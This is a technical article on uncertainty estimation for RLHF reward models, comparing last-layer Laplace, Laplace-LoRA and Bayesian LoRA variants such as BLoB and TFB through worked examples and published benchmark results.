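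A simpler rule is to label the pair whose reward gap has the largest standard deviation, √(gᵀH⁻¹g). In the worked example this is 0.72 for a one-unit difference in feature 2 and 0.22 for the same difference in feature 1, so the next label should go to a pair that differs in feature 2. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to choose both the prompt and the two answers.

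They also construct a case where choosing prompts at random fails. All prompts but one involve the same feature difference, and the exception depends on a second direction. If the labelling budget is much smaller than the number of prompts, random sampling will probably miss the exception, and the reward model then ranks that prompt's answers in the wrong order.

They tested their rule with GPT-2 and film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. The rule reached higher accuracy with 5% of the available comparisons than random selection did with 40%. This gain is larger than the one Cercola and colleagues found, but the task was easier.

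### Dropping the weights from the curvature

The theory in Das and colleagues uses the H given above, but their experiments replace it with an unweighted matrix:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I$$

They do this to save computation. Each sᵢ depends on θ̂, so the whole sum in H has to be recomputed whenever the head changes. V doesn't depend on θ̂, so a new comparison only adds one outer product. *RewardUQ* uses V for the same reason. A developer who fits the posterior once, after training, saves almost no computation by using V, since the weights in H can be calculated directly from scores that are already available.

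V is the matrix that Bayesian linear regression would give if annotators reported the size of each reward gap with a noise variance of 1. A choice between two answers carries much less information. The weight s(1 − s) is at most 0.25, so V overweights every comparison by a factor of at least four, and by a factor of about 150 when the reward gap is five.

In the worked example, V has 101 and 5 on its diagonal, which lowers A's standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.20 and B's from 3.6 to 2.2. A's variance shrinks by a factor of 4.9 and B's by 2.6. Where there are no data, both matrices give the same variance, 1/λ. So dropping the weights makes the error bars too narrow wherever there are data, and it narrows them most for familiar answers.

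Multiplying every error bar by a constant can't undo this uneven shrinkage unless the prior also changes, as it does in Das and colleagues' proof. Let κ be the largest value of 1/(s(1 − s)) over all possible pairs and allowed head weights. If V uses κλ in place of λ, the variance from H is at most κ times the variance from V. Computed from only the two groups in the example, κ is 5.07, and the limits are 0.19 for A and 14.0 for B, close to the correct 0.19 and 12.9. But κ can grow exponentially with the size of the head's weights, so the limit may be too loose to be useful for a confident reward model.

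This matters little for choosing which pairs to label, because that choice depends only on how the pairs rank. It matters more when a developer subtracts the error bar from a reward, because the size of the penalty then depends on the error bar's scale.

The prior also needs checking in the code. *RewardUQ* prints a training objective that adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, but its printed curvature matrix adds λI to a sum over comparisons. Averaging divides the loss by the number of comparisons, N, so a matching matrix would need NλI instead of λI. With 62,000 training comparisons, the two prior precisions differ by a factor of 62,000.

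### The case for stopping at the last layer

The best-known argument comes from image classification. ReLU networks, whose units pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian over the last layer alone stops a two-class network's confidence from approaching 100%.

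The worked example shows why. Multiply an answer's features by a large number t. The score grows in proportion to t, and so does its standard deviation, so their ratio settles down. If m and v are the original score and variance, the averaged probability of beating a reference answer with features (0, 0) approaches

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The ceiling is about 75% for B, where the ordinary reward model would approach 100%. For A, it is 99.9%. The theorem guarantees a ceiling below 100%, but in a direction with plenty of data it can be too high to help much.

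Kristiadi and colleagues then tested the idea on pairs of image classes, using random noise scaled up by a factor of 100 as the unfamiliar input. The ordinary networks averaged about 99% confidence or more on the noise, and the last-layer posterior reduced this to between 51% and 68%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from an average of 96% to 76% for two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The researchers had tuned the prior precision to give low confidence on noise, so the method would probably do less well on unfamiliar inputs it had not been tuned for.

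With more than two classes, the last-layer version often matched or beat Laplace approximations over all layers and made predictions up to a hundred times faster. One exception was a network trained to read handwritten digits, which was still 99.9% confident about extreme noise with the last-layer posterior, but 56% confident with an all-layer version that used Kronecker factors.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to reward models. A text can't be multiplied by 100 the way a numeric input can, and most language models rescale the final internal vector to a roughly fixed length before it reaches the head. A strange answer can therefore get a large variance only if its features point in an unusual direction.

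Theoretical results that apply directly to preferences also support using zᵀH⁻¹z as a measure of uncertainty, even without a Bayesian prior. Zhu et al. and Das et al. both prove that the error in the estimated head is small in directions that the comparisons cover well, as measured by matrices like V and H. But both proofs assume that the features are fixed and known, and that the true reward is a linear function of them.

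### What the features can hide

If the network gives a strange answer the same features as a familiar one, the last-layer posterior gives both the same score and the same error bar. In the worked example, any text with features (2, 0) scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.44, whether it is a good answer or a loop of repeated phrases. More comparisons of the usual kind make this worse, because they narrow the error bar for those features, which still don't distinguish the good answer from the loop.

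How often this happens depends on the network. A pretrained language model's features carry a lot of information unrelated to quality, which may make a strange answer stand out. Training on comparisons rewards only features that predict the annotators' choices, so it could remove some of that information. But *RewardUQ* found that last-layer methods did better on a backbone already tuned for reward modelling than on a generic one, so tuning the features can also help.

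The posterior also ignores uncertainty about the features. Cercola and colleagues trained the last two layers of their reward model, about 6 million weights, and put a posterior over roughly 512 of them. They used the comparisons to train the features, then counted the same comparisons as evidence about the head.

For the same data, trained weights and λ, a Gauss-Newton posterior over more of the weights can never give a smaller variance. The predictive variance is the largest value of

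$$\frac{(J^\top u)^2}{u^\top H u}$$

over all directions u in which the weights may move, and freezing the earlier layers only removes directions from the search. The last-layer variance is therefore a lower limit on what a posterior over the whole network would give.

Ono and colleagues prove a similar result for a different measure, the smallest change in the weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage. Allowing changes only to the head always makes the answer look at least as robust as allowing changes to every weight. To check whether the head-only measure still ranks answers sensibly, they added random noise to all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter reward model and recorded how often each answer's advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the head-only measure, and the correlation stayed stable as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

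That is encouraging for head-only methods, though it doesn't quite test last-layer Laplace. The measure divides the size of the advantage by the distance between an answer's features and the group average. Large advantages would tend to keep their sign under noise anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the features contributed. The measure also treats all directions in the head's weight space alike, whereas H distinguishes those that annotators have tested from those they haven't.

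## A posterior over the low-rank adapters

The main obstacle to a posterior over the LoRA adapters is the size of the curvature matrix. Yang and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on the output layer of Llama-2-7B and on the query and value matrices of its attention layers. They estimate that these adapters have 6 million trainable weights. The full curvature matrix would therefore have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and take up 144 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

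Laplace-LoRA ignores curvature between layers, represents each layer's curvature as a product of two smaller matrices, and compresses the larger matrix.

### Splitting each adapter into two layers

An adapter adds BAa to the output of a frozen weight matrix, where a is the input. Yang and colleagues treat this as two linear layers in a row. The matrix A turns the d = 4,096 numbers of the input into m = 8 numbers, where m is the LoRA rank, and B expands them back to 4,096.

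Take any linear layer with weights W, input a and output Wa, and let δ be the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is δaᵀ. Flattened into a vector, this is the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ, which lists every product of an entry of a with an entry of δ. Its outer product separates into an input part and an output part:

$$(a \otimes \delta)(a \otimes \delta)^\top = aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top$$

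This is exact for a single input vector. The curvature adds up many such terms, and a sum of Kronecker products usually isn't a Kronecker product itself. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with a product of two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i a_i^\top \otimes \delta_i\delta_i^\top \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i a_i^\top\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\delta_i^\top\Big)$$

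The first sum is the input factor and the second is the output-gradient factor. The replacement loses the record of which inputs occurred with which gradients.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there are two training examples. One involves only input 1 and output 1, the other only input 2 and output 2. The curvature is 1 for the two weights that connect these pairs and 0 for the other two, but K-FAC gives all four a curvature of ½. With λ = 0.1, this raises the variance of the first two weights from 0.9 to 1.7 and lowers that of the other two from 10 to 1.7. K-FAC can therefore greatly overstate how well the data support a new combination of familiar inputs and outputs.

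### Compressing the large factor

For A, the input factor is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the output-gradient factor is 8 × 8. For B, the sizes are the other way round. Either way, one factor is as big as the frozen matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid training. Laplace-LoRA therefore approximates the large factor as QQᵀ, where Q has d rows and only q columns. The table uses q = 10, the value in Yang and colleagues' worked example:

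| Stored for one small layer (A or B) | Numbers | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 32,768 | 131 kB |
| Their full curvature matrix | 1.07 billion | 4.3 GB |
| Both Kronecker factors, uncompressed | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| Both Kronecker factors, with q = 10 | 41,024 | 164 kB |

Llama-2-7B has 32 attention layers, so adapters on the query and value matrices add 128 of these small layers. Their factors would take 8.6 GB uncompressed and 21 MB compressed.

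Computing the large factor first and compressing it afterwards would still require the memory for the large factor. The algorithm instead builds Q as the training data come in:

1. Set Q to zero.
2. Run a training example through the network and take the layer's new vector, which is its input for A and its output gradient for B.
3. Append this vector to Q as an extra column.
4. Compute a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the columns point along each.
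5. Keep the q strongest directions, scaled by their singular values, as the new Q.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the data run out.

The small factor needs no compression, so the algorithm simply adds it up.

The result can depend on the order of the data. Suppose q = 1 and the first vector has length 3 and points in direction 1, followed by a hundred vectors of length 1 in direction 2. Each new vector is weaker than the stored one, so step 5 discards it. The true sums of squared lengths are 9 for direction 1 and 100 for direction 2, but the algorithm ends with 9 and 0. Yang and colleagues mention that one can append several vectors at once, and batches of 16 would be enough here to make direction 2 the stronger one.

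### Computing λ and the variance

Let P be the small factor, with the 1/N absorbed into it, and write P = TTᵀ. The curvature of one small layer is then

$$H_\ell = P \otimes QQ^\top + \lambda I = (T \otimes Q)(T \otimes Q)^\top + \lambda I$$

The data part has rank at most mq, which is 80 when m = 8 and q = 10. (The worked example in the paper's appendix has m = 4, although the experiments used rank 8.) So the data can constrain at most 80 of the layer's 32,768 directions, and the remaining directions keep their prior variance of 1/λ. The remaining calculations only require inverting, or taking the determinant of, an 80 × 80 matrix:

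$$S_\ell = I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(T^\top T) \otimes (Q^\top Q)$$

By the matrix determinant lemma, the marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \lambda) \approx -N L(\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \log\det S_\ell$$

Yang and colleagues maximize the objective by taking 100 gradient steps on λ. Their printed pseudocode is unsafe to copy because it gives F + λI as the covariance instead of the inverse covariance, and adds the weight penalty instead of subtracting it. As printed, the objective grows without bound as λ increases. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) ran the released Laplace-LoRA code and printed the formula with the correct signs in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*.

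The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of H_ℓ without building any large matrix. Let G be the gradient of the reward with respect to the layer's weights, arranged with d rows and m columns. The layer contributes

$$v_\ell(x,y) = \frac{\lVert G\rVert^2}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\, u^\top S_\ell^{-1} u, \qquad u = \mathrm{vec}(Q^\top G\, T)$$

and the predictive variance v(x, y) is the sum over layers. The first term is what the variance would be with no data at all. The second subtracts the part that the training data have settled.

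In a small example with d = 2, m = q = 1, T = 1, λ = 1 and Q = (3, 0)ᵀ, the data give information about only the first weight. An answer with gradient (2, 1)ᵀ has a prior variance of 5. Since u = 6 and S = 10, the variance falls by 6²/10 = 3.6, to 1.4. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix directly also gives 4/10 + 1/1 = 1.4.

### Adapting the recipe to reward models

A multiple-choice model has one output per choice, so Yang and colleagues needed a gradient for each output, a covariance matrix across the outputs, and random samples from the resulting Gaussian to average the answer probabilities. A reward model has only one output, so scoring an answer requires one gradient and no sampling.

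That gradient still requires a backward pass through the network, whereas ordinary scoring needs only a forward pass. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a limitation of Laplace-LoRA. Best-of-16 needs 16 separate gradients, but standard training code returns only their sum over a batch, so the developer also has to change the code to collect them separately.

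The bigger change is in the likelihood. K-FAC becomes more complicated because each training example is now a comparison of two answers, and because each answer is a sequence of tokens that all pass through the same adapter weights.

Start with the tokens. As Kuśmierczyk and colleagues write it, a layer's gradient for one text is a sum over token positions:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$$

Squaring this sum produces terms that link every pair of tokens. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes K-FAC-expand, which avoids those terms by treating every token position as a separate training example. If 100 tokens each contribute a gradient of 1 for a weight, the exact squared gradient is 10,000, but K-FAC-expand gives 100. If half of them contribute −1 instead, the exact value is 0 and K-FAC-expand still gives 100. Yang and colleagues'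 printed formula has one input and one gradient per example, so an implementer has to decide how to handle multiple tokens.

The same thing happens between the two answers. A comparison's exact contribution to the curvature is s(1 − s)gg^⊤ with g = J⁺ − J⁻, the difference between the answers' gradients. Multiplying it out gives

$$gg^\top = J^+J^{+\top} + J^-J^{-\top} - J^+J^{-\top} - J^-J^{+\top}$$

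The last two terms cancel whatever the answers have in common. Code that handles the answers as separate rows of a batch can easily omit these terms, because δδᵀ is the same whether δ raises or lowers the preferred answer's lead.

Suppose one weight raises both answers' scores equally, with a gradient of 10 in each. Changing it doesn't affect the comparison, so its exact curvature is 0. Without the cross terms, and with s = ½, the curvature is 0.25 × (100 + 100) = 50. If λ is 1, omitting the cross terms therefore reduces the weight's variance from 1 to about 0.02.

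When all the candidates share that gradient too, this does not harm their ranking, and it removes some of the irrelevant variance that a shared shift adds to every score. It is a problem when a property is constant within each training pair but varies among the candidates. For instance, if both answers in every training pair were in English, the comparisons would contain no evidence about how switching language affects the reward, yet the posterior could give that effect a low variance, as if it had been well tested.

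### The Pythia reward model

In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model built on Pythia-70M. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 instruction-response pairs from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for research on learning from feedback. The policy then generated two answers to each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and picked the better one.

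The small model learned from these choices through rank-8 adapters, with no dropout or weight decay. The LoRA scaling constant α was 16. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by α/m, here 16/8 = 2, so the adapter's output was doubled. Training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 8 and texts of up to 500 tokens.

After training, Yang and colleagues fitted the Laplace posterior with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Penalizing answers for the variance of their predicted rewards reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

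The paper doesn't report λ, the method for choosing it, or the number of columns kept in Q, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess at settings that strongly affect the error bars. The experiment is also a weak test of the compression, because Pythia-70M's internal vectors have only 512 entries. A 512 × 512 factor takes about 1 MB and would fit in memory uncompressed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a heavily compressed Q would work as well for a reward model with billions of parameters.

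### Losing the links between layers

Laplace-LoRA gives each small layer its own block of H and sets all entries between blocks to zero, even those between the A and B of the same adapter.

Imagine two weights in different layers, and comparisons that only ever tested their sum, with g = (1, 1) and a total weight of 100. With λ = 1, the full matrix gives these variances:

| What the answer's score depends on | Full matrix | Separate blocks |
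|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two weights, which the data tested | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Their difference, which the data never tested | 2 | 0.02 |

Using separate blocks makes the two answers look equally well supported. With one such weight in each of 128 layers, the tested sum would have a variance of 1.3 instead of 0.01. Ignoring the links between layers can therefore make error bars too wide for familiar answers and too narrow for unfamiliar ones, even though the method is meant to tell them apart. Real gradients won't be this neatly arranged, and the size of the error in practice depends on how strongly the layers' effects on the reward are correlated.

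Cutting Q down to q columns has a more predictable effect. It only removes curvature, so for a fixed λ it can only widen the error bars relative to those from the full Kronecker factors. But a discarded direction gets variance 1/λ even if the data constrained it moderately well, which is the same variance as a direction the data gave no information about.

Keeping only each weight's own curvature saves even more memory, but Yang and colleagues found this diagonal version less reliable than Kronecker factors on their question-answering models.

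### The arbitrary sizes of A and B

Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, and with it every score. More generally, *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) notes that

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

for any invertible m × m matrix R. There are infinitely many ways to write the same reward model, and the Laplace posterior gives different error bars for them.

The gradient for A is proportional to B, and the gradient for B is proportional to A, so rescaling the factors can change the gradients without changing the model. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) analyses this as a problem for optimizers. In Laplace-LoRA, the rescaling also changes the variance. Suppose an answer's gradients for A and B each have a squared length of 1, λ is 1, and the data don't constrain either gradient's direction. The variance is then 2. Multiplying B by 3 and dividing A by 3 changes the squared lengths to 9 and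 1/9, which raises the variance to about 9.1.

In directions that the data constrain tightly, the curvature grows with the gradient, so the variance hardly changes. The distortion is concentrated in the directions that the data constrain weakly, which are the ones that should help identify unfamiliar answers. Only stretching causes this distortion, because a prior with the same precision for every weight is unchanged by rotation.

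Tuning λ doesn't fix this and can make it worse. If A and B initially had the same length, the rescaling raises ‖θ̂‖² by a factor of 4.6. The marginal likelihood is then highest at a λ about 4.6 times smaller, assuming the number of well-determined directions stays roughly the same. The variance ends up near 41 instead of 2.

Weight decay during training would help balance A and B, since the penalty for a given product BA is smallest when the two are equally large. Without weight decay, the final error bars can depend on the scale of A's random starting values, which is a software default. A developer could also rebalance A and B before fitting the posterior without changing any score.

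The best λ also depends on the LoRA rank m, so a value tuned at one rank won't suit another. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that, for trained factors with entries of a typical size, the linearized variance in loosely constrained directions is proportional to α²/(mλ). The best λ should therefore fall as the rank rises. They tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, to sort news articles by topic. The best λ on validation data fell from about 2,500 at rank 4 to about 160 at rank 64, close to the predicted 1/m scaling. These models were classifiers, but the formula comes from the adapter's structure and should apply to reward models as well.

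### Choosing λ with little data

Choosing λ by marginal likelihood can also give very poor results when there are few training examples for millions of adapter weights. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trained a classifier on 64 labelled news articles. It was 86% accurate using the trained weights alone, but averaging its predictions over a posterior with λ chosen this way cut its accuracy to 40%. A reward model's mean scores wouldn't be affected in the same way, but a penalty based on such a posterior could be far too large.

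They propose estimating λ before fine-tuning, from how the pretrained model's errors on different examples vary together. This worked better than the marginal likelihood in all 35 of their runs with up to 1,024 examples. But the method needs a pretrained model that can already make a rough attempt at the task, and a reward model's head usually starts untrained. They leave such cases to future work.

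Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) also found that Laplace-LoRA did poorly in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian adapter methods, when training began with ten examples and added ten at a time. They suspect the cause was a poor curvature estimate. Preference datasets usually contain thousands of comparisons, so this mainly matters for reward models in narrow domains.

### What adapters can detect that the head can't

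An adapter posterior, unlike a head-only one, can give different error bars to two answers with the same final features, because the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights depends on the activations inside the network at every token.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of 100 tokens contributes a gradient of length 1. In a varied answer, the gradients might be nearly perpendicular, so their sum would have a squared length of about 100. In a loop of repeated phrases, they might point in nearly the same direction, giving a squared length of up to 10,000. Where the data provide little curvature, the loop's variance would then be up to about 100 times larger. But if the repeated phrase is common in the training comparisons, the data may have constrained that direction well, and the loop would get a narrow error bar.

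There is some evidence that the inner layers matter. Yang and colleagues broke down the uncertainty in their question-answering model's outputs by layer and found almost all of it in the lower layers. A separate posterior over only the output layer's adapter gave far less uncertainty when they chose λ by marginal likelihood. Choosing λ on validation data instead raised that uncertainty sharply and made the predictions reasonable, so a smaller λ can make last-layer error bars wide enough overall. The same breakdown requires no extra computation for a Laplace-LoRA reward model, because v(x, y) is already a sum over layers.

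The posterior may not need to cover every layer. When Yang and colleagues restricted it to the top 8, 16 or 24 layers of Llama-2-7B, they found no clear trend, though using more than 8 layers usually gave better predictions.

A reward model also has a head, which developers normally train alongside the adapters. A posterior over the adapters alone leaves out uncertainty about the head's weights. The simplest fix is to give the head its own block and add its variance, zᵀH⁻¹z, to the sum.

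A posterior over the adapters assigns no uncertainty to the frozen weights. If the adapters cover only the query and value matrices, a mistake from the pretrained network widens the score's error bar only when changing those adapters would also change the score.

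## Adapters trained or adjusted to be Bayesian

Laplace-LoRA takes a finished adapter and estimates the uncertainty in its weights from the curvature of the loss around them. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this two-stage approach leads to a worse posterior, because ordinary training picks the weights without regard to uncertainty. Its method, Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, learns the variances during fine-tuning. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, which keeps the finished adapter and adds as much random noise as possible without an unacceptable loss of performance. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fits the uncertainty during training, as BLoB does, but generates the adapter's randomness from much smaller matrices.

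| Method | What is random | When the spread is fitted | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | After training, using gradients | Closed-form variance from one gradient per output |
| BLoB | A, with a separate variance for each entry | During training | Average over sampled adapters, usually 10 |
| TFB | A, with one noise scale for the whole model | After training, using forward passes only | Average over 10 sampled adapters |
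| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B, through small random matrices | During training | Average over 2 to 4 sampled adapters, or the mean weights alone |

The experiments behind the three newer methods used models that answer questions or predict text, not reward models.

### Learning the variances during training

BLoB gives each entry of A its own mean and standard deviation:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_{ij},\, \Omega_{ij}^2)$$

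Wang and colleagues keep B as an ordinary matrix, arguing that noise in both matrices would make the early outputs fluctuate too much. This also halves the extra memory.

Training minimizes the expected loss plus the KL divergence between this distribution, q, and the prior, p:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim q}\big[N\,L(A,B)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert M\rVert^2 + \lVert\Omega\rVert^2\big) - \sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij} + \text{const}$$

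Each training step draws a random A, computes the loss, and adjusts M, Ω and B by backpropagation. The expected loss penalizes noise that worsens the predictions. The logarithm stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero, and the term in M is ordinary weight decay.

The result is closely related to the Laplace approximation. If the loss has curvature c in the direction of one weight, noise with standard deviation Ω raises the expected loss by cΩ²/2. Minimizing over Ω then gives

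$$\Omega^2 = \frac{1}{c+\lambda}$$

which is the Laplace variance for a single weight. The two methods differ when the loss isn't a simple bowl. BLoB then responds to the average curvature over the region its noise reaches, and the mean can move to a flatter region.

BLoB also treats the entries of A as independent, so it can give an untested combination of weights as narrow an error bar as a tested one. Laplace-LoRA's separate blocks can cause the same problem, but BLoB can have it even within one layer.

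Software often multiplies the KL term by an adjustable factor w, which changes the variance to w/(c + wλ). With λ = 1, lowering w from 1 to 0.1 reduces the variance from 0.038 to 0.004 when the curvature c is 25, but leaves it at 1 when the curvature is zero. The factor therefore controls how much the error bars differ between familiar and unfamiliar answers.

Part of BLoB's benefit comes from better mean weights. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p for the correct answer, on several commonsense question sets. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average NLL was 1.74 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.65 for BLoB's mean weights without sampling. The paper's own method, IVON-LoRA, replaces the usual optimizer with one that learns a variance for every adapter weight, and its mean weights had an average NLL of 0.80. Laplace-LoRA can't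 improve the mean weights because it leaves them unchanged after training.

BLoB gives each example in a batch different noise to speed up training. But when it is adapted to comparisons, the two answers in each comparison must share one draw of A. If the code treats them as separate examples, shared shifts no longer cancel. Omitting the cross terms in Laplace-LoRA causes the same fault.

### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

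TFB starts by rewriting the trained adapter. A singular value decomposition gives B = U diag(ρ)Vᵀ, so U diag(ρ) and VᵀA have the same product as B and A. TFB then adds noise with standard deviation τ/ρᵢ to the entries in row i of VᵀA, and searches for the largest acceptable τ:

$$\max\, \tau \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\ell(\tau) - \ell(0)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here ℓ(τ) is the average loss under that noise, measured on an "anchor" dataset, which can be the training data. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.3% of the original loss. In their timing tests, the search took at most five rounds of bisection on 500 examples.

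Laplace-LoRA's error bars depend on the arbitrary sizes of A and B. TFB avoids this by dividing by ρᵢ, so every equivalent pair of factors gives the same noise in the product BA.

But TFB doesn't distinguish between directions that the data constrain and directions they don't. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 25 in one direction and 0 in another. With λ = 1, the Laplace variances are 0.038 and 1. If TFB is allowed to raise the total loss by 0.5, it gives both directions a variance of 0.04. An unfamiliar answer can still get a wide error bar if its score is unusually sensitive to the weights, but not simply because no comparison constrains the weights it depends on.

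The fixed tolerance is also hard to justify as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Doubling the number of similar comparisons should narrow the posterior, but it leaves the average loss roughly unchanged, so τ barely changes. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is locally convex, the search is equivalent to variational inference with some weight on the KL term. The usual posterior corresponds to a weight of 1/N, which a fixed 0.3% tolerance doesn't generally produce.

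TFB has a practical advantage for third-party reward models, whose training comparisons are often unavailable. Its anchor data don't need labels, because the model's own predictions can be used instead. A developer could therefore collect new pairs of answers and label them with the reward model's preferences, if the model's adapter is available separately from the pretrained weights.

Shi and colleagues tested TFB on Llama-3.1-8B using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, TFB reduced an ordinary adapter's ECE from 16.4% to 11.6%, compared with 9.3% for Laplace-LoRA and 5.4% for BLoB. When they discarded BLoB's learned variances and applied TFB to its mean weights, the ECE was 6.5%, so a single noise scale recovered most of the benefit of BLoB's separate variances.

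### Generating the adapter from smaller random matrices

Bayesian-LoRA borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarize a large distribution with a few "inducing" variables. In the question-answering experiments, each A and each B had its own 9 × 9 random matrix C. Learned projections T₁ and T₂ expand C to the size of the adapter matrix, and further noise is added:

$$A \mid C \sim \mathcal{N}\big(T_1\, C\, T_2,\; \gamma^2\, \Sigma\big)$$

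B has the same form. The distribution of C starts as a Gaussian and passes through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible transformation that can make it skewed. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[N\,L(A,B)\big] + \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(q(C)\,\|\,p(C)\big) + \frac{D}{2}\big(\gamma^2 - 1 - 2\log\gamma\big)$$

where the sum covers all the small matrices and D is the number of adapter weights. The last term is zero at γ = 1 and about 1.8 per weight at γ = 0.1. With the 4.48 million adapter weights in one of the experiments, that adds up to about 8 million, far more than the loss on a few thousand questions. The printed objective therefore pulls γ strongly towards 1, which leaves the learned covariance Σ to do most of the work of controlling the noise.

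The method adds about 0.42 million parameters, takes 1.23 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA, and uses almost no extra memory. Developers can merge the mean weights into the pretrained model and score at the usual speed, or sample adapters to get a spread of scores. Two samples take about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and four take 2.8 times as long.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and then tested it on other subjects. On two similar science sets, Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated, with ECEs of 5.5% and 3.1% against 8.1% and 5.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA did better on three of the four more distant subjects, including law (16.5% against 23.9%), but worse on engineering (20.4% against 12.8%). These results are weak evidence about overoptimization, because changing the exam subject is different from searching for answers that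 exploit a scoring error.

Other methods create the randomness differently. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise in A depend on the input, while keeping each adapter's mean output equal to that of ordinary LoRA. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the gradient steps, so that training samples several adapters from the posterior. These samples don't have to follow a Gaussian, but the paper's convergence guarantee doesn't rule out sampling separate peaks of the posterior in the wrong proportions.

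### How Laplace-LoRA compares in a shared benchmark

Samplawski and colleagues ran several of these methods under the same conditions in Bayesian Adaptation Gym. The benchmark covers Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion. All tasks are multiple-choice or yes/no questions, on subjects including common sense, logic circuits and medical images. In the main experiments, every method used rank-8 adapters and four random seeds, and the sampling methods averaged 10 predictions. The benchmark also includes ScalaBL, a variational method that keeps only m random numbers per adapted layer, where m is the LoRA rank.

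The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter text model, with ECE followed by NLL. Lower is better for both.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, 1,119 training questions | Winogrande, 640 training questions | Winogrande, 10,234 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.9%, 0.83 | 22.7%, 2.61 | 5.3%, 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8%, 0.28 | 12.6%, 0.58 | 5.8%, 0.37 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 6.5%, 0.64 | 19.8%, 1.80 | 5.2%, 0.36 |
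| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9%, 0.85 | 18.9%, 0.61 | 2.3%, 0.34 |
| BLoB | 3.0%, 0.26 | 10.8%, 0.61 | 3.5%, 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6%, 0.26 | 12.5%, 0.65 | 2.3%, 0.39 |
| TFB | 6.5%, 0.58 | 19.9%, 1.87 | 4.1%, 0.36 |

Laplace-LoRA's calibration error on ARC-Challenge comes from underconfidence. It answered 88% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 43% implies an average confidence of about 45%. ECE grew with model size, from 5.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 45.7% at 14 billion. Laplace-LoRA's good NLL on the smaller Winogrande set may partly hide the same fault, because underconfidence raises NLL only slightly on hard questions with two options, where assigning 50% to each option would always give an NLL of 0.69.

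With about 10,000 Winogrande questions, however, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL and tied for the lowest ECE. This setting is the closest in the table to reward modelling, because each question is a choice between two options and preference datasets often have thousands of comparisons. The differences between methods were small at this dataset size.

TFB barely helped on the smaller Winogrande set, probably because the adapter had memorized its training questions. If the training loss is close to zero, an allowed increase of 0.3% permits almost no noise.

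Samplawski and colleagues rate BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL as the most promising methods. They call Laplace-LoRA inconsistent and criticize its memory use, which grew much faster with model size than the other methods' did. But the ranking depends on the task. When the model selected its own training examples, ScalaBL, ensembles and TFB did well, while BLoB did only about as well as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter.

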